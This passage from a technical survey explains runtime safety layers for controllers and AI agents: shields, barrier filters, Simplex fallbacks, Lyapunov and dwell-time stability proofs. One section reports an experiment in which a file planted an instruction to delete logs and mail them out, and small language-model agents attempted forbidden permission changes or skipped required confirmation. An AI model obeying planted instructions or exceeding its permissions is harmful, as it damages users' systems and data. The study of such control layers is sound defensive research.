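A cart on a track of squares shows why the deletion has to repeat. Its speed is the number of squares it moved in the last step, from 0 to 3, and can change by at most one per step. At speed 3 the cart therefore has to move at least two squares in the next step, and at speed 2 at least one. The first round deletes the three states in which this causes a crash: speed 3 with one free square ahead, speed 3 with none, and speed 2 with none. The second round deletes speed 3 with two free squares, because even full braking leaves the cart at speed 2 with no free square. A layer that checked only one step ahead would miss this state. The third round deletes nothing, so the cart is safe at speed 2 with at least one free square and at speed 3 with at least three.

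In Alshiekh and colleagues' main example, the environment also has moves. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so the shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a threshold that came from the search and was not written into the rule.

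The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Developers have to keep this kind of shield running after training, because there is no guarantee that the agent has learned to avoid unsafe actions.

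Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction. A barrier filter has no such guarantee. In the second row of the cart table, the filter slowed the cart even though full speed would have been safe for one more step.

Both results depend on the abstraction. If the plant does something that the abstraction excludes, such as a burst of 3 litres per second into the tank, the layer counts as having won the game, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything from then on. The abstraction also records what can happen but not how likely it is, which probabilistic shields take into account.

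### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", starts from a controller that engineers already trust. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting to explain how a simple component can back up one that we can't verify. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that we can prove correct. We let the fast program rearrange the list and then check that the result is in order, which is easy. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. For a steering command, there may be no such test of correctness,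 but the layer can still test whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can handle. If it might not, the layer rejects the command. Otherwise, the layer accepts it without knowing whether it is correct.

To build such a layer, engineers choose a fallback and work out its recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this as a set R of acceptable states from which the fallback keeps all later states in R. Such a set is controlled invariant, since the fallback always supplies an action that keeps the state in R. At each step, a decision module predicts where the agent's proposed action would take the plant. If the next state is certain to lie in R, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. By the same induction as before, the plant never leaves R.

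Instead of predicting the effect of each proposal, engineers often shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one step, and the module switches to the fallback whenever the current state lies outside the smaller set. The ideal cart covers at most 0.2 m per step, so a layer whose fallback is to stop would switch as soon as h fell below 0.2. The module can also return control to the agent, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), where it does so once the system is safe and stable again.

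The Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by Sha's account had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. An even simpler fallback is the predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground.

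Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple fallback controller, that the fallback always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have planned for. Even then, the agent can use only the states from which the fallback can recover, so a weak fallback confines even a capable agent to a small region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of the recoverable region constrains the switching rule. Some recent work therefore aims at better fallbacks. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing designs set no deadline for recovery and do not try to enlarge the safe operating region.

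*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that engineers can also replace the advance proof with checks during operation. In this kind of design, the layer verifies a sequence of future commands before relying on it. If the check runs out of time, the layer falls back on a stored sequence that has already passed. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoid colliding even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

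### What each construction needs and costs

| Construction | Knowledge of the plant | Work in advance | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | A model that predicts the next state for any action, and a valid h | Finding h and proving it valid | An optimisation over actions |
| Shield | A finite abstraction that covers everything the plant can do | Solving a game over all abstract states | A table lookup |
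| Simplex | A model of the plant under the fallback, and a bound on what one step of the agent can do | Verifying the fallback and computing its recoverable set | A prediction or a distance check |

A shield needs the least precise model, and the search finds the safe set automatically, but the number of states can be too large to search. A plant with six variables, each divided into 100 intervals, has a trillion abstract states before we include those of the automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields took at most two seconds each to compute, but the plants were small grids and simple abstractions.

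A barrier filter avoids listing the states, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. In discrete time this problem is usually non-convex for nonlinear plants (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *State-action control barrier functions*), so the solver may be slow or return a poor answer. The quadrotor example is easier because its barrier conditions are linear in the action.

Simplex seems like the best choice when a trusted controller already exists, as it did for the 777. Its drawback is that switching interrupts the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) compares two safety layers on a robot arm that picks up an open bag. One switched to a safety policy, which prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The other made small corrections that guided the arm to a safer grip, and the arm finished the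 task.

The constructions can also be combined. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses barrier functions to find the recoverable set of a Simplex fallback.

### Finding a valid barrier function

Engineers can find barrier functions systematically by convex optimisation if the plant is linear, piecewise linear or polynomial, as He, Shi and colleagues note. No method works for every nonlinear plant. In practice engineers often design a function by hand, and it may be unsafe or so cautious that the agent can do little.

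In principle an exact answer exists. Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin in state s right now, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Without disturbances, the best function V satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from s, if the layer acts as well as possible. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest controlled invariant set free of failures. V is also a valid barrier function on that set, because the equation implies that some action leads to a state where V is at least as high. Computing V on a grid is much like solving the shield game with numbers instead of yes-or-no values, and the work also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

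Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate barrier functions, penalising the network at each sampled state where it violates the barrier condition. A network that satisfies the condition at every sample may still violate it at a state in between, and one such state is enough to invalidate the inductive safety proof.

For the robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues had no equations for a bag spilling its contents, so they used camera images that people had labelled as spilled or not spilled. They trained a model to predict how the scene would develop and learned a barrier function on the model's internal representation. On the real arm, this raised the rate of safe, completed tasks to 80%, from 38% with the switching layer. This large improvement was measured rather than proved, and they say that neural approximations of this kind lack formal guarantees.

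Engineers can sometimes recover the guarantee if the learned function's error has a known bound. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) learn a function of both the state and the action, so the filter can check a proposed action without predicting the next state. They offer no guarantee for the version trained by reinforcement learning, because its error could be arbitrarily large. For a version that learns from a controller already known to be safe, they prove that the constraints hold if the error stays within a bound. The group's 2023 paper shows that if the exact function satisfies its condition with a margin, a sufficiently close approximation still satisfies it. Engineers still have to establish the error bound for all relevant states, not only the sampled ones.

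Another approach is to train a neural network as a barrier function first and then prove that it is valid. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call this proof the main bottleneck. Their method divides the state space into small regions and, in each one, replaces the network, its slope and the plant's equations with simple linear bounds guaranteed to contain the true values. If the bounds show that the barrier condition holds, the region passes. If they show a violation, the network is not a valid barrier function. If they are too loose to decide, the method splits the region in two and tries again.

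For one network with two layers of 64 units, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal, a general solver for such formulas. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in under two and a half minutes, while dReal timed out. The hardest case required about three million regions and 36 minutes. These results are for continuous time, so applying them to a layer that acts only once per step requires a further argument about what happens between its actions.

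*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) works directly with the discrete-time condition. It certifies a network by checking samples. If the check finds a counterexample, developers can add it to the training data and retrain. The paper's example network has only two layers of ten units.

The largest proofs so far rely on special structure in the plant. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, consider monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic is an example, since more cars now never means fewer later. Their result also requires that an unsafe state stays unsafe if its variables rise, as with a limit on traffic density.

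Their function B is low in safe states and high in unsafe ones, the reverse of h, and it never falls when a variable rises. They divide the state space into boxes and look only at two corners of each, the bottom corner b with the lowest value of every variable and the top corner t with the highest. In the simplest version, with the controller's action included in f, the check for each box is

$$B(b) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(t)) \le \delta$$

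Take any state x in the box with $B(x) \le \delta$. Since b lies below x, $B(b) \le B(x) \le \delta$, so the check gives $B(f(t)) \le \delta$. Since x lies below t and the system preserves order, f(x) lies below f(t), so $B(f(x)) \le \delta$. Checking the two corners therefore proves the bound for every such x, even though the box contains infinitely many states.

Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify a freeway model with 1,000 variables in about nine minutes and a network of coupled oscillators with 13,659 variables in about thirteen minutes. The two methods they compared it with either ran out of memory or had not converged after twelve hours. On a standard population model, both of those methods succeeded with two variables but failed with three.

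The assumptions exclude many plants. The hot-water tank does not qualify as it stands, because it is unsafe both when nearly empty and when nearly full. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, although the resulting bounds can be loose. If training fails to satisfy all the checks, the program returns no certificate. The method needs no equations, only a simulator that can start from any chosen state. However, the user must already know that the plant is monotone, since finitely many simulator runs cannot establish it.

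## Can a layer guarantee that things never get worse, or that they eventually settle?

A barrier filter can keep a cart away from a wall forever even if the cart never reaches its goal. To prove that a system improves, or at least settles, engineers need to measure how far it is from where it should be and prove that this distance shrinks.

### Lyapunov's conditions

The usual measure is a Lyapunov function V. Let the target be the state x = 0, and write $\|x\|$ for the distance from it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the conditions for discrete time. V has to be small near the target and large far from it, which they express with two bounds:

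$$\alpha_1(\|x\|) \le V(x) \le \alpha_2(\|x\|)$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are continuous functions that are zero at zero and increase without limit. What follows depends on how V changes in one step:

- If $V(x[k+1]) \le V(x[k])$ always holds, the target is stable. The state stays as close to it as we like, provided it starts close enough.
- If $V(x[k+1]) \le V(x[k]) - \alpha_3(\|x[k]\|)$ always holds, with $\alpha_3$ a function of the same kind, the target is asymptotically stable. The state then also converges to it.

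If the conditions hold only in some neighbourhood of the target, the conclusions cover only runs that start near it.

The proof of stability is a chain of inequalities. Take $V(x) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$, which lies between $\|x\|^2$ and $4\|x\|^2$. If V never rises, then

$$\|x[k]\|^2 \le V(x[k]) \le V(x[0]) \le 4\|x[0]\|^2$$

so the state never gets more than twice as far from the target as it was at the start.

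To prove convergence, suppose the state stayed at least a distance r from the target forever. V would fall by at least $\alpha_3(r)$ at every step and would eventually be negative, which is impossible. So at some step the state comes within r of the target. V is then at most $\alpha_2(r)$ and never rises above that value afterward. Since r can be as small as we like, V tends to zero, and so does the distance.

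### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Engineers prove four things about such a measure: that it never rises, that it tends to zero, that it ends up below some bound, and that it ends up below that bound by a known step. The table compares five measures, all starting at k = 1.

| Measure | Never rises | Tends to zero | Ends up below 1.5 | Known deadline for getting below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
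| $V[k] = 5$ | Yes | No | No | None |
| $V[k] = 1 + 1/k$ | Yes | No | Yes | Step 3 |
| $V[k] = 5 \times 0.8^k$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Step 6 |
| 5 until a customer replies, then 0 | Yes | If the customer replies | If the customer replies | None |
| 1, 3, 0, 0, 0, … | No | Yes | Yes | Step 3 |

A system whose measure never rises has monotonic stability, even if the measure is stuck at 5 forever.

A measure that falls at every step may still not converge to zero. For example, 1 + 1/k takes the values 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on, but stays above 1 because the decreases keep shrinking and total only 1. Lyapunov's condition for convergence rules this out by requiring a minimum decrease at each distance from the target.

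A shorter version of the condition requires only that V fall at every state other than the target. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use it for plants whose equations have no jumps. With jumps it can fail. Let V(x) = x, and let the system follow

$$x[k+1] = \begin{cases} 2 - 1/x[k] & \text{if } x[k] > 1 \\ x[k]/2 & \text{if } 0 \le x[k] \le 1 \end{cases}$$

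V falls at every state except zero, but a run that starts at 2 takes the values 1 + 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, … and never reaches 1. The rule jumps at x = 1, and a control layer can introduce the same kind of jump when it switches between actions. A proof about a switching layer therefore needs the minimum fall.

The simplest assumption that gives a deadline for getting near the target is that V falls by at least a fixed amount at each step. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, by Wu, Clark and colleagues, requires V to fall by at least η per step everywhere outside a small ball around the target. If V starts at 5 and η is 0.1, the state must enter the ball within 50 steps, since V would otherwise reach zero outside the ball, where it must be positive. The paper exempts the ball from this requirement because numerical verification breaks down close to the target. V may rise inside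 the ball, so the state can leave again, but the paper's theorem guarantees that it always returns.

A layer can enforce monotonic stability the same way it enforces a safe region, by blocking every action that would raise V. For every c, the set of states with V ≤ c is then invariant. This works only if every state has an action that does not raise V, and it can rule out necessary detours. If V is the distance to the target, the layer keeps a robot stuck in a dead end, because the robot would have to raise V to get out.

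### When disturbances keep coming

Wind can push V up whatever the layer does, so "never rises" is often too much to ask of a physical system. Input-to-state stability (ISS) is the guarantee that bounded disturbances cause only bounded departures from the target. Schoellig and colleagues define it by

$$\|x[k]\| \le \beta(\|x[0]\|, k) + \gamma\Big(\sup_{j<k}\|w[j]\|\Big)$$

The first term depends on the starting point and fades to zero as k grows. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero if there has been none. To prove the guarantee, one finds a V that satisfies the earlier bounds and, for some increasing function σ with σ(0) = 0,

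$$V(x[k+1]) \le V(x[k]) - \alpha_3(\|x[k]\|) + \sigma(\|w[k]\|)$$

Suppose we have shown that

$$V[k+1] \le 0.8\,V[k] + 0.1$$

Each step removes a fifth of V, and the disturbance adds at most 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives $V[k+1] - 0.5 \le 0.8\,(V[k] - 0.5)$, and therefore

$$V[k] \le 0.5 + 0.8^k\,(V[0] - 0.5)$$

From V = 5, the bound falls to 1.10 after nine steps and 0.98 after ten, and it tends to 0.5. V is therefore guaranteed to be below 1 by the tenth step, but it isn't guaranteed to reach zero. The system isn't monotonically stable either, because V can rise from 0 to 0.1 in one step. If the disturbance can add twice as much, the bound's limit doubles to 1.

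*Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) restates a known result: if a system's equations are continuous and it has input-to-state stability, there is a function V that proves it. Failing to find such a function therefore does not show that the system lacks the property. A popular variant of the condition requires V to fall only when it is large compared with the disturbance. *Relaxed ISS Small-Gain Theorems for Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) warns that this is not enough for discontinuous systems, because the variant does not limit how far V can jump in one step when V is small.

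The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* applies this theory to language models by treating the model's error as a bounded disturbance. Nobody can read that bound from the model's parameters, but a layer can impose one by letting the model adjust a trusted controller's command by at most a fixed amount. The bound then holds whatever the model proposes, and engineers can work out the effect on V from the plant's equations. A smaller permitted adjustment keeps the system closer to its target but limits what the model can contribute.

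### Decrease on average over several steps

Some good behaviour increases any obvious measure of distance from the goal for a while. In a standard test problem, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but can exert only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The pendulum has to swing back and forth to build momentum, so it moves away from the target several times before reaching it.

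Long and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which Fürnsinn, Ebenbauer and Gharesifard introduced in 2023. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ be the next M states after x. A generalized Lyapunov function satisfies

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x)$$

for every x other than the target, where the weights $\sigma_i(x)$ are non-negative and average at least 1. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 1, V may go from 4 to 5 and then to 2, because the average of 5 and 2 is 3.5.

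The condition forces at least one of the next M values to be lower than V(x), because otherwise their weighted average could not be lower. Repeating the argument from the state with that lower value gives a still lower one, and so on. If the policy and the plant are continuous, V can rise only a limited amount between these lower values, and Long and colleagues prove that the target is asymptotically stable.

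They used the condition in two ways. For policies already trained by reinforcement learning, they built V by adding a correction, learned by a neural network, to the policy's own estimate of future cost. With M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for a pole on a moving cart, the condition held at every state they sampled, 10,000 for the pendulum and a million for the cart. As with neural barrier functions checked only at samples, this is strong evidence but not a proof. They also excluded a small ball around the target from the check, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it.

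They also trained new controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and verified these with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. This does give a proof, and looking further ahead enlarged the region from which the system provably reaches its target:

| System | Verified volume, M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
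| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about a tenth for the other two, and verification took longer. Long and colleagues have not applied the method to systems with many variables, such as humanoid robots.

The weaker condition also does not guarantee invariance, which a control layer may need. With an ordinary Lyapunov function V, a run that starts in the set of states where V ≤ c stays there, so the same function proves safety and convergence. With the generalized kind, a run can leave that set for a few steps before it returns. The verifier separately checks that the run stays within a larger permitted domain, so the engineer has to make sure that the whole domain is safe.

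### Proving that something settles by counting

Engineers can prove eventual settling, also called eventual stabilisation, for one part of a system on its own. When that part can take only finitely many values, the proof often needs only a way of counting changes, not a Lyapunov function of the plant.

Consider an invented layer that gives an agent a permission level from 0 (read only) to 3 (everything allowed). Each fault lowers the level by one, unless it is already 0. The layer may also raise the level, by any amount up to level 3, but at most twice in the whole life of the system. Let g be the current level and b the number of upward changes left. The proof tracks the number

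$$4b + g$$

Let g be the current level and b the number of upward changes left. A fault that changes the level lowers g by 1 and leaves b alone, so 4b + g falls by 1. An upward change lowers b by 1 and raises g by at most 3, so 4b + g falls by at least 1. Since 4b + g is a whole number and never negative, the level can change only finitely many times before it settles. A run that starts at level 3 with two upward changes left starts at 4 × 2 + 3 = 11, so its level can change at most 11 times.

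Eleven changes are possible. The levels could be

3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3, 2, 1, 0

and 4b + g then counts down from 11 to 0, one at a time.

The proof limits the number of changes but not when the last one happens. If faults are rare, it may come after ten years, and until 4b + g reaches 0, we can't tell from a log whether the level has settled for good. However, a twelfth change in the log would refute the claim "at most 11 changes". The counting argument therefore proves a safety property first, and the liveness property follows from it.

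If upward changes are unlimited, the proof fails because no finite b can count the ones that remain. The level could alternate between 3 and 2 forever, falling at each fault and rising at each restoration. Proving that it settles then requires another assumption, such as that faults eventually stop. After the last fault the level can only rise, so it changes at most three more times. But that assumption is about the agent and the plant, which the first proof did not need to consider.

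If upward changes are limited to two and faults never stop, the system can settle only at level 0. An operator who wants the agent to keep working must then grant new upward changes, and if the operator can do this indefinitely, the system is no longer guaranteed to settle.

The proof does not include the plant, which here is the cart. The level settles even if the cart is rolling into the wall, and reducing the agent's permissions to 0 does not apply the brakes. 4b + g is not a Lyapunov function of the cart, because it does not depend on the cart's position or speed. Anyone who reads that a system "provably stabilises" therefore needs to check which part of it settles.

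### A layer that may always halt

If the layer can permanently halt the system at any time, it is easy to prove that the system eventually settles. A rule such as "halt after 100 steps" is enough. But the proof may mean only that the system stops working.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a layer for language-model agents with a HALT action that hands control to a person and ends the episode. They assume that HALT leads to a safe state whenever no harm has happened yet. A layer that permits only HALT therefore meets any limit on risk, and they call that layer "safe and useless".

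Their experiments show that settling reveals little about what work was done. Three language models of different sizes had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production file. In some episodes, a file contained a planted instruction to delete logs and mail them out. The layer blocked forbidden calls and asked the model again, halting after four blocked calls in a row. Episodes also ended after at most ten executed calls, so every episode settled within 40 proposals.

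| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe without the layer | Unsafe with it | Successful without the layer | Successful with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The smallest model began every episode with a forbidden call to change file permissions. It never completed the task and always halted safely, so it satisfies the safety and settling guarantees as well as the largest model does. The middle model improved because the layer let it continue after a refusal, and it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. It could not have done so if the layer had halted at the first forbidden call.

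One precaution is to define halting separately from ordinary actions, as *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* does with its fallback. If the fallback counted as an action the agent could propose, and were certified safe in every state the layer has not ruled out, the layer would always have a safe action available. It would then never have to reject every action, and theorems about that case would never apply.

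Not every system has a state in which it can halt. A payments agent can stop between two transfers, but an aircraft in flight cannot. It can circle only until its fuel runs out, so its fallback has to be a controller that keeps it flying and eventually lands it.

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop. According to *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), a filter that relies on braking as its backup has to plan further ahead than the stopping time. For this car, that means more than 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. The safety proof in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) assumes that the switch to the stop mode is instantaneous. It also requires engineers to verify in advance that stopping works from every state where the switch can happen. For a moving machine, the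 assumption that the layer may always halt is therefore a claim about the plant that someone has to prove.

### Why blocking cannot create progress

A layer that can only allow or block actions cannot guarantee that a refund eventually arrives. If the agent proposes only no-ops, the refund never arrives, whatever the layer decides.

The argument applies to exactly those liveness properties that inaction violates. A layer can enforce "the agent eventually stops acting" by halting, because inaction satisfies that property. Settling is therefore much easier to guarantee than success, though both are liveness properties. Ray's theorem about gates rules out enforcing even "eventually stops acting", but only because it also requires the gate to let every compliant run through unchanged.

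A blocking layer can keep the goal reachable. Baheri and Wei's procedure for building a layer forbids actions one at a time until the risk is low enough, and where it can, it avoids cutting off every route to the goal. "The goal never becomes unreachable" is a safety property, so a layer with an accurate model can enforce it. But the agent still has to follow a route to the goal, and the smallest model in their experiment never did.

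A layer that can substitute actions has more power, since it could issue the refund itself if the agent idles. But to guarantee the refund in every case, the layer needs its own procedure for completing the task from any state, and a proof that the procedure works. The layer is then a second agent, and the guarantee comes from its procedure rather than from its checks on the first agent.

### Filters that stop the system in the wrong place

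A filter can also stop an agent from reaching a goal it would have reached without the filter. For example, a robot might always head straight for a target 5 metres away, in small steps, with a round pillar directly in its path. The side of the pillar facing the robot is 3 metres from the target. A barrier filter executes the allowed action closest to the one the robot chose, which here is to move straight ahead more slowly. So the robot creeps up to the pillar and comes to rest there, 3 metres short of the target, without ever hitting the pillar or moving farther from the target.

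Control theorists call such a place an undesired equilibrium. If it is unstable, a robot slightly to one side gets round the pillar, and only a robot exactly on the line gets stuck. If it is asymptotically stable, runs that start anywhere in a region around it converge to it.

The algebra is tractable when the plant, controller and constraint are all linear, and *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) works out when a filter adds resting points in that case. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) give a complete answer for continuous-time plants with two state variables. They assume the unfiltered system converges to its target from every starting state, but adding the filter may make some runs diverge even though they never violate the constraint.

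Their example is a car with a filter that limits its sideslip, the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves, to 2 degrees on one side. While the filter holds the car at this limit, no steering is left to control how fast the car turns. Below 12.9 m/s the turning dies out by itself, but above that speed it grows. At 10 m/s every run returns to straight driving. At 30 m/s, a car that starts without sideslip recovers only if its initial rate of turn is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside this range, the filter steers harder and harder and the car turns faster and faster, with the sideslip still within its limit. Without the filter, the same model is stable at every speed.

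Real cars have a steering limit that the model omits. Once the filter needs more steering than the car has, no available action satisfies the barrier condition, and the safety guarantee also fails. Kiss and colleagues recommend checking the constraint for this defect before relying on a filter for recovery. With two variables, the check requires only the sign of one quantity. With three, that check is no longer sufficient. In one of their examples, the filtered system passes the check but oscillates indefinitely from most starting points.

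As a remedy, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) proposes tuning the controller and the filter together instead of adding a filter to a finished controller. The method simulates runs from 512 random starting points and penalises distance from the target, both along the way and at the end. It then adjusts the controller's gains, the rate at which the filter lets the margin shrink, and the weights that define the "closest" action, and repeats. If the initial controller is stable and the step sizes are suitable, the controller provably stays stable without the filter at every stage.

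They tried it on a simulated robot that moves in a plane at whatever velocity the controller commands:

| Safe region | Unwanted resting points before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disk | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside one round obstacle | One, stable | Apparently one, unstable |
| Among five elliptical obstacles in a box | Four, three of them stable | Some, all unstable |

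After tuning, every simulated run reached the target. The proof covers safety and the stability of the unfiltered controller, but not the disappearance of the traps, which was observed only in these runs.

Better tuning cannot remove the resting point behind a single obstacle. From some starting points the robot passes the obstacle on the left, and from others it passes on the right. If the commands vary continuously with position, there must be starting points in between from which the robot passes on neither side. At best, the resting point is unstable, so the slightest push dislodges the robot.

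Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, describe a different failure. In a system of two masses with a flexible connection, the equations with the filter inactive and those with it active are each stable, yet the system diverges because it keeps switching between them. They prevent this by designing the controller so that its commands always satisfy the barrier condition. The filter then never intervenes, so there is no switching and the system provably converges. The result covers linear plants with one linear constraint, and only if the constraint and its successive rates of change determine the whole state. The design can also require large control inputs. With four state variables, doubling the rates at which the barrier lets the margin shrink eventually multiplies the controller's gains by about sixteen.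 For engineers who want to keep an existing controller, they also give a test of whether one quadratic Lyapunov function works for both sets of equations.

A learned agent can adapt to its filter during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers training in which every run starts inside the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe, and the filter keeps it there. A policy that is nearly optimal for the filtered system is then also nearly optimal among all safe policies, so the filter need not reduce the performance a safe policy can achieve. However, the theorem assumes that training has already produced a nearly optimal policy for the filtered system.

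Each of the three approaches adapts either the agent to the filter or the filter to the agent. A developer who later replaces the agent keeps the safety proof but has to establish convergence again.

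## How often may an agent change the settings before the loop becomes unstable?

A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow to steer a car, but it can choose settings for a faster controller that does the steering. The model occasionally picks a target, parameters or an operating mode, and the controller uses that choice until the model makes another. Engineers can prove in advance that the controller is stable under each available setting on its own, but these proofs don't cover a run in which the settings change.

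### Stable modes can combine into an unstable system

Take a plant with two state variables, x and y, and a controller with two modes:

$$\text{Mode 1: } (x,y) \mapsto (2y,\,0) \qquad\qquad \text{Mode 2: } (x,y) \mapsto (0,\,2x)$$

Each mode by itself brings every state to zero in two steps. Mode 1, for example, takes (x, y) to (2y, 0) and then to (0, 0). Now start at (1, 0) and alternate:

| Step | Mode | State afterwards |
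|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| 3 | 2 | (0, 8) |
| 4 | 1 | (16, 0) |

Switching modes at every step makes the state grow fourfold every two steps. Each mode replaces one variable with twice the other. A second step in the same mode would erase the result, but the switch comes first and the other mode doubles it again.

### How long to wait

Suppose each mode p has its own Lyapunov function $V_p$, with two properties:

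- While mode p is active, $V_p(x[k+1]) \le a\,V_p(x[k])$ for some a between 0 and 1.
- For any two modes p and q and any state x, $V_q(x) \le \nu\,V_p(x)$ for some ν ≥ 1.

A switch does not move the plant, but it changes which function measures the distance from the target, and the new function may give a value up to ν times higher. If the layer keeps every mode for at least N steps, the measure changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most $\nu a^N$. This is below 1 exactly when

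$$N > \frac{\ln \nu}{\ln(1/a)}$$

For a = 0.8 and ν = 4, the right-hand side is 6.2, so seven steps are enough. The factor is 0.84 with seven steps but would be 1.05 with six.

Seven steps between switches are only just enough to guarantee stability. If V starts at 5 and the mode never changes, V stays below 1 from step 8 onward. The bound guarantees this only from step 64 if the mode switches every seven steps, but from step 8 if it switches every 20.

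The rule is sufficient but not necessary, and the wait it requires depends on the chosen functions. For the two modes in the example, $V_1 = x^2 + 5y^2$ and $V_2 = 5x^2 + y^2$ give a = 0.8 and ν = 5, so the rule requires eight steps. Replacing both fives with 20 gives a = 0.2 and ν = 20, which reduces the requirement to two steps, the true minimum. A long required wait may therefore result from a poor choice of functions rather than from a plant that switching easily destabilizes. If one function works for every mode, ν is 1 and the agent need not wait.

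The layer can also limit the size of each change. If a small change has ν = 1.2, the layer can allow one at every step, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is below 1. Eight such changes multiply to a factor of 4.3, so a gradual move takes about as long as the seven-step wait for one change with ν = 4, but without a jump in V. Every intermediate setting must also be stable.

### Waiting on average

A fixed minimum wait has a drawback: if the agent picks an unsuitable mode, the layer has to keep it until the time is up. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, note that in a nonlinear system the state can run off to infinity in the meantime. They therefore allow occasional quick switches, as long as switching is slow on average. In discrete time, the condition is that any K consecutive steps contain at most

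$$N_0 + \frac{K}{N_a}$$

switches. $N_a$ is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound $N_0$ allows for bursts. Multiplying the decrease at each step by the increase at each switch gives

$$V[K] \le \nu^{N_0}\left(a\,\nu^{1/N_a}\right)^K V[0]$$

The bound tends to zero if $N_a > \ln\nu/\ln(1/a)$, the same threshold as before. Allowing bursts multiplies the bound by $\nu^{N_0}$. With ν = 4 and $N_0$ = 3, V may temporarily reach 64 times its starting value, which can take the plant far outside a safe region.

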